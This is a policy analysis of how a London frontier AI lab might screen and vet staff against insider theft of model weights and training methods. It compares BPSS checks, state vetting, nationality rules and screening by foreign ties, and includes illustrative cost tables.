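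The remaining argument for screening is that it gives colleagues a minimum level of trust. An engineer can share files with a new recruit more comfortably if someone has confirmed the recruit's name, past jobs and right to work. Searle found that staff in a high-security organisation valued their vetting as a badge, partly because it took time and effort to obtain, so people may feel differently about a certificate that arrives in three days.

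Trust of this kind can also make an organisation less careful. Martin said many employers, particularly private ones, check people during recruitment and then do very little, because they assume that anyone without a serious criminal record will stay trustworthy. More than four years after Google hired Ding, its security staff initially accepted his assurance that he had deleted the files.

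## Whether the model suits a frontier AI lab with international staff

A frontier AI lab in London recruits worldwide, so many of its new staff have few British records to check. An employee with the right access could copy something that took years to make. Whether ordinary checks are enough depends on what each recruit could take and how well the lab's other defences would limit the loss.

### What an insider could take

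The model weights are the most obvious target. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. But the files are large, so a thief needs time and either bandwidth or a storage device. The lab can also keep them on a few servers.

Training methods are harder to guard because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, so an insider may not need to copy a file to take them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that learned a lab's unpublished methods could therefore save years of work.

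The experts Brass-Gershovich's team consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal something at a conference or in casual conversation without meaning harm. A check on a candidate's past would not identify people likely to do this.

### London offices and foreign researchers

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Anthropic and OpenAI each employed around 200 people in the city in 2026, according to Eastern Eye. OpenAI's new King's Cross office, due to open in 2027, will have room for 544, and the company wants London to be its largest research hub outside the United States (RTÉ, *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*). Anthropic has taken space for 800 (The Next Web, *US AI giants are colonising London*). If both companies fill their offices, they will add more than 900 people. Many will work in sales, policy or customer support and need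 no access to research.

Labs don't publish the nationalities of their staff, so the best figures describe the field as a whole. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article on the law and policy website Just Security, cites two. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

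Neither figure is specific to London. The 70% also includes people who need quite different checks, since someone born abroad may have lived in the same country since childhood. A London lab should still expect a large share of its researchers to have studied or worked abroad recently.

### What labs and the AI Security Institute require

Labs have disclosed more about how they control access than about how they screen recruits. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights. That month it also revised its safety policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats this level of security was meant to stop. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted who could discuss sensitive projects and had installed fingerprint scanners at some office doors.

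Government contracts can require some of a lab's staff to pass the BPSS. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the British government had chosen it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, with its engineers working alongside civil servants. The Ministry of Justice agreed in October 2025 to provide ChatGPT to 2,500 of its staff, and Google's cloud business won a defence contract in September 2025. Employees who need access to government assets for such work must pass the BPSS, but the requirement does not extend to colleagues training the next model, even in the same building. The cooperation agreements that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed with the government in 2025 are statements of intent, so they do not impose the BPSS by themselves.

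The closest British comparison is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before release. AISI tells applicants that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain.

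AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advertisement for researchers who study the control of AI agents, requires successful candidates to pass the BPSS and a criminal record check before appointment. It also states a "strong preference" for people eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check. People of any nationality can apply, but that check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, so the preference favours established residents.

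AISI requires stricter vetting for work on some dangerous subjects. Its *Research Scientist* advertisement, for a post on chemical and biological risks, requires Developed Vetting, which usually requires at least ten years' residence in Britain. AISI therefore restricted who could apply, though it is usually more open. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, asked applicants for a post that also required Developed Vetting to state their current nationality, their nationality at birth and whether they had lived in Britain for the past ten years.

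AISI's approach shows that a British employer with sensitive AI work can use the BPSS to hire internationally and reserve vetting for particular posts. A private lab can adopt only part of this approach, because it cannot sponsor its own staff for vetting. Some of its engineers may also be able to copy a model's weights, which is a greater risk than being allowed to test the model.

### Security levels for different attackers

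RAND, an American research institute, gave labs a common security scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of the scale's five levels describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich's team later applied the scale to training methods and gave more detail on personnel.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Personnel measures for weights (2024) | Measures added for training methods (2026) |
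|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training | None |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Regular training and drills | Exit procedures and protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider threat programme | New-hire screening, spot checks and monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Advanced insider programme and occasional integrity tests | Reporting of relationships, strict travel rules, compulsory holidays and job rotation |
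| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material | Staff with clearances, each confined to one compartment |

Pre-employment screening first appears at level 3 of RAND's scale, alongside monitoring of current staff. The BPSS could therefore meet part of level 3, but it would leave a lab well short of level 4. RAND warned that level 2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

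The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants labs to be able to reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. In a May 2025 talk called *Security*, one of its co-leaders estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and said that some model weights were still on researchers' own machines. This was one person's estimate and labs have had time to improve, but it suggests that defences against insiders were incomplete then.

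*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's draft standard published in March, is the most detailed attempt to design private screening for this threat. It divides posts into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a long disclosure form modelled on the American government's vetting questionnaire, and people at the top two levels and their referees are also interviewed. The lab screens staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

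Staff at the third sensitivity level and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and the few at the fifth, who look after the model weights, accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that does not mean their companies have adopted it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop the most capable states, even with all these measures.

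### Screening 200 hires

Suppose a London lab hires 200 people, sorts them by what they will have access to, and gives each group different checks. This arrangement is illustrative, since no British standard is written for AI labs.

| Group | Hires | Before they start | Before they get sensitive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive access | 100 | The four BPSS checks | Nothing further |
| Research code | 80 | The four BPSS checks | Five years' history, degree checks, foreign police certificates, a search of publications and a declaration of outside ties |
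| Model weights | 20 | The four BPSS checks | The same checks as for research code, plus references from line managers, financial enquiries and an interview about outside ties |

Basic criminal record checks cost £20 each, or £4,000 for all 200, and the results should arrive within two weeks. The right-to-work check through the Home Office's online service is free.

Suppose half the people in each sensitive group have recently lived abroad long enough to need a foreign police certificate. That makes 40 people in the code group and 10 in the weights group. For simplicity, each has lived in only one other country.

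| Country | Code group | Weights group | Total fees | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 3 | $270, plus fingerprinting | 48 hours to 100 days, depending on the method |
| India | 8 | 2 | £150 through the High Commission | 7 to 30 days for applications made in India |
| France | 4 | 1 | Free | A few days to 2 weeks |
| China | 8 | 2 | About £904 through a screening company | About 7 working days if the candidate applies in person in China |
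| Singapore | 4 | 1 | None, because the police are unlikely to issue one | No certificate |
| South Korea | 4 | 1 | None, because certificates are not available for British jobs | No certificate |

The total is about £5,054 plus $270, or roughly £26 for each of the 200 hires. The Chinese figure is based on the University of Huddersfield's price of £90.41 per check, and other screening companies may charge more or less. Degree checks, credit searches and fingerprinting would cost extra.

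Staff time would probably cost more. If the lab asked one former employer about each hire and had the same results as Reed, it would receive about 122 replies, and 38 of them would differ from the candidate's account. At three hours each, resolving these discrepancies would take 114 hours, or about three weeks' work for one person.

The lab would also learn little from those replies about the people with the most access. It would receive about 12 references for the 20 people in the weights group, and only about two would contain more than dates. The lab should therefore ask to speak to line managers and former supervisors, who may be more willing to talk than an HR department is to write.

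Ten of the 50 people with foreign histories would have no police certificate, including two due to work with model weights. If the Chinese applications also failed, 20 people would have no certificate, including four due to work with the weights. The lab would have to rely on references and proof of residence for everyone without a certificate.

Most of these checks could finish within a few weeks, although a slow university or an FBI request made entirely by post could take much longer. Until the checks are done, the lab could let people work on published models and ordinary software, but should not give anyone access to the weights.

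### Baseline checks with tightly controlled access

The case for relying on baseline checks starts with evidence that most insiders turn against their employer after they join. A lab that cannot predict who will do so can still limit what any one person could take. RAND considers it critical at level 3 to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and to give those who keep it software that lets them use the weights but makes copying difficult. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend a physical limit on how quickly data can leave the place where the weights are stored, to stop a theft even if every other defence fails.

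With such controls, a recruit's past matters less, so the lab can hire quickly from any country without having to judge anyone's loyalties. The controls also apply to infiltrators whom no check would have found, and to long-serving staff whose circumstances have changed.

This argument is much stronger for model weights than for training methods. A limit on data transfers cannot stop a researcher from explaining a method to a new employer from memory. The engineers who grant access or maintain the logs may also be able to bypass the controls. Baseline checks could be enough for many researchers but too weak for these engineers.

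The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a lab aggressively reduced the number, for instance to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The 20 new hires in the example would take up most of a limit in the low tens, before counting existing staff.

### State vetting for people with access to weights

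Supporters of state vetting argue that a private employer cannot see the evidence that matters most, such as the intelligence behind MI5's alert about the China General Technology Research Institute. If stolen model weights could harm a whole country, it seems odd for the state to vet a junior official who handles SECRET papers but not an engineer who can copy the weights.

American proposals have moved towards government help with personnel security at AI companies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers more access to government vetting programmes. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes personnel security one of five parts of a proposed national programme to protect AI. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI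 companies on securing their most advanced models. Just Security reports that this could include help with personnel vetting.

The American system would also give labs vetting that continues after a person starts work, which the BPSS lacks. In *The Personnel Vetting Process*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues describe automated checks for foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime and other warning signs. These checks have replaced government reinvestigations every five to ten years. Continuous checks are better suited to insiders who turn after they join, although many of the American insiders described earlier held clearances when they began taking material.

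The main drawback in Britain would be the loss of international staff. A researcher who arrived for a doctorate at 22 and stayed would usually be at least 32 before qualifying for Developed Vetting. In the example, the 10 people in the weights group who have recently lived abroad would normally fail the ten-year residence requirement, and some would also lack the two years usually needed for a Security Check. The lab could lose half the group on residence grounds alone.

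Delays would add to the problem. The National Audit Office reported in January 2023 that UKSV had missed its targets for processing clearances, though its performance may have changed since. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that American hiring and clearance procedures were too slow to bring outside AI specialists into government during a national security crisis. A British university lost sponsorship while waiting for a decision on two Chinese students, and a lab could similarly lose researchers to a foreign rival that offered immediate access.

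State vetting would be most useful for a small number of posts, such as those held by people who can move raw model weights or change the security controls. The lab would need other senior research jobs for people who cannot qualify, or the residency requirement for vetting would limit their whole careers. The British government would also have to create a route to sponsor people who do no government work.

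### Excluding some nationalities from some roles

The strongest argument for nationality rules is that some governments can pressure their citizens abroad, often through relatives at home, and a lab may be unable to detect it. A rule based on a passport is also quick to apply and doesn't depend on a candidate's honesty.

American export law already restricts some access by nationality. Just Security explains that the United States has a policy of refusing licences to share military technical data with Chinese nationals. A lab cannot always predict whether a model will produce such data, particularly during tests of whether it can help someone make a weapon. An American lab may therefore have to keep some employees out of those tests, which is a much narrower restriction than barring them from the company's models.

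In June 2026 the American government went much further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access.

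Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, so the order does not seem to have been a response to spying by staff. But the case shows how crude a rule based on citizenship can be. Under the order, a British engineer in London who had passed Developed Vetting would have lost access, while an American colleague with no vetting would not have been covered.

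A British lab that excluded Chinese researchers on its own initiative would probably break discrimination law, despite the ruling in *Xu v Binary.ai*. It would also lose much of its talent, because 38% of researchers at leading conferences hold a first degree from China, although not all of them are Chinese citizens. A lab should restrict people by nationality only where a law or contract requires it, and only for the work the requirement covers.

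### Screening by conduct and ties

Another approach is to examine what a person has done and whom they still answer to. Just Security bases its model on an American arms export rule under which nationality alone does not prohibit access. In certain cases, an organisation can instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with government agents or business ties.

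The depth of screening would depend on access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of sanctions and similar lists. The lab would review the contacts of people who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests. The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would face questions about foreign influence and financial vulnerability, much as they would for an American security clearance. The lab would keep checking this last group after they started.

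This would catch problems that a nationality rule would miss, such as a British scientist with an undisclosed contract abroad. It would also let candidates explain their circumstances. A foreign grant would be a poor reason to reject a researcher who took it six years ago, published the results and has no remaining obligation to the funder.

However, screening staff by their foreign contacts can amount to screening them by nationality. Someone with parents in Shanghai will travel to China and speak to Chinese citizens far more often than a colleague from Leeds. If the lab counted every family visit as a warning, it would mostly flag Chinese staff and would need to justify the disadvantage under British law. It should give more weight to contact with government officials and to ties that create an obligation, such as a paid post or a promise to share results. Pressure on relatives is still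 a risk, but an employee is more likely to report it if the lab doesn't treat having family abroad as suspicious.

The other weakness is that a private lab has to rely heavily on what people tell it. A trained intelligence officer could leave suspicious contacts out of their account, and the lab could not check it against secret records. The lab therefore needs tight access controls to limit what that person could take.

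For a London lab, a person's conduct and ties are the fairest and most useful basis for most screening decisions. They work for staff of all nationalities, including British, and the lab can start using them without new legislation. The greatest remaining risk comes from the small group who control the weights and the security systems, and help from the state would add the most with this group.

### Offices outside Britain

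Much of this approach would work in another country. A lab can grade posts by the access they give, meet recruits in person, contact universities and former employers, and ask everyone the same questions about outside ties. The right-to-work check, the check of tax records and the rules on unspent convictions would not transfer, because each depends on British law or records.

Local law can also restrict the additional checks. In California, where most American frontier labs have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an outside investigation of a candidate must disclose the investigation's nature and scope, get the candidate's written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told American senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not share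 a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but it would make a mistaken recommendation harder for the candidate to challenge.

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to give non-American citizens and foreign offices equivalent screening. They are also unsure how much monitoring is feasible under state laws in California and Illinois. Equivalent screening matters because offices often share the same systems. If London staff had to pass thorough checks but another office could reach the same files after a quick identity check, a spy would apply to the other office. The lab should set the evidence it needs for each level of access, let each office collect it lawfully, and withhold that access where an office cannot.

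### Additions to the baseline

Divided access matters most, because it limits the damage from people whom the other checks miss. At least two people should have to approve any operation that could copy or move weights, and researchers should see only the training methods they need. Brass-Gershovich's team considers dividing access the main structural defence against a planted employee at level 4. But it hinders AI research, where people often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so a lab might begin by dividing access to the weights and a few of its most valuable methods.

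Just Security recommends that labs log what employees ask internal models and what the models produce, because a model can generate sensitive information that no stored file contains. Someone outside the employee's team should review unusual activity, and the same rules should apply to everyone with the same access.

Declarations of foreign ties take little effort, and the Ding case shows why a lab should ask for them again after hiring. The 100 people with sensitive access in the example could each make one every year and report important changes as they happen. The lab could also ask the 20 who work with weights to give notice of foreign travel and report unusual approaches.

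Repeat screening is the least effective of the four, because few insiders are likely to be convicted of a crime before they act. New basic certificates for the 100 people with sensitive access would cost £2,000, and the lab could renew them every 13 to 18 months, following the SL5 draft. At each renewal, it could also briefly interview the person about changes in their work, finances and outside commitments, and remove access they no longer need.
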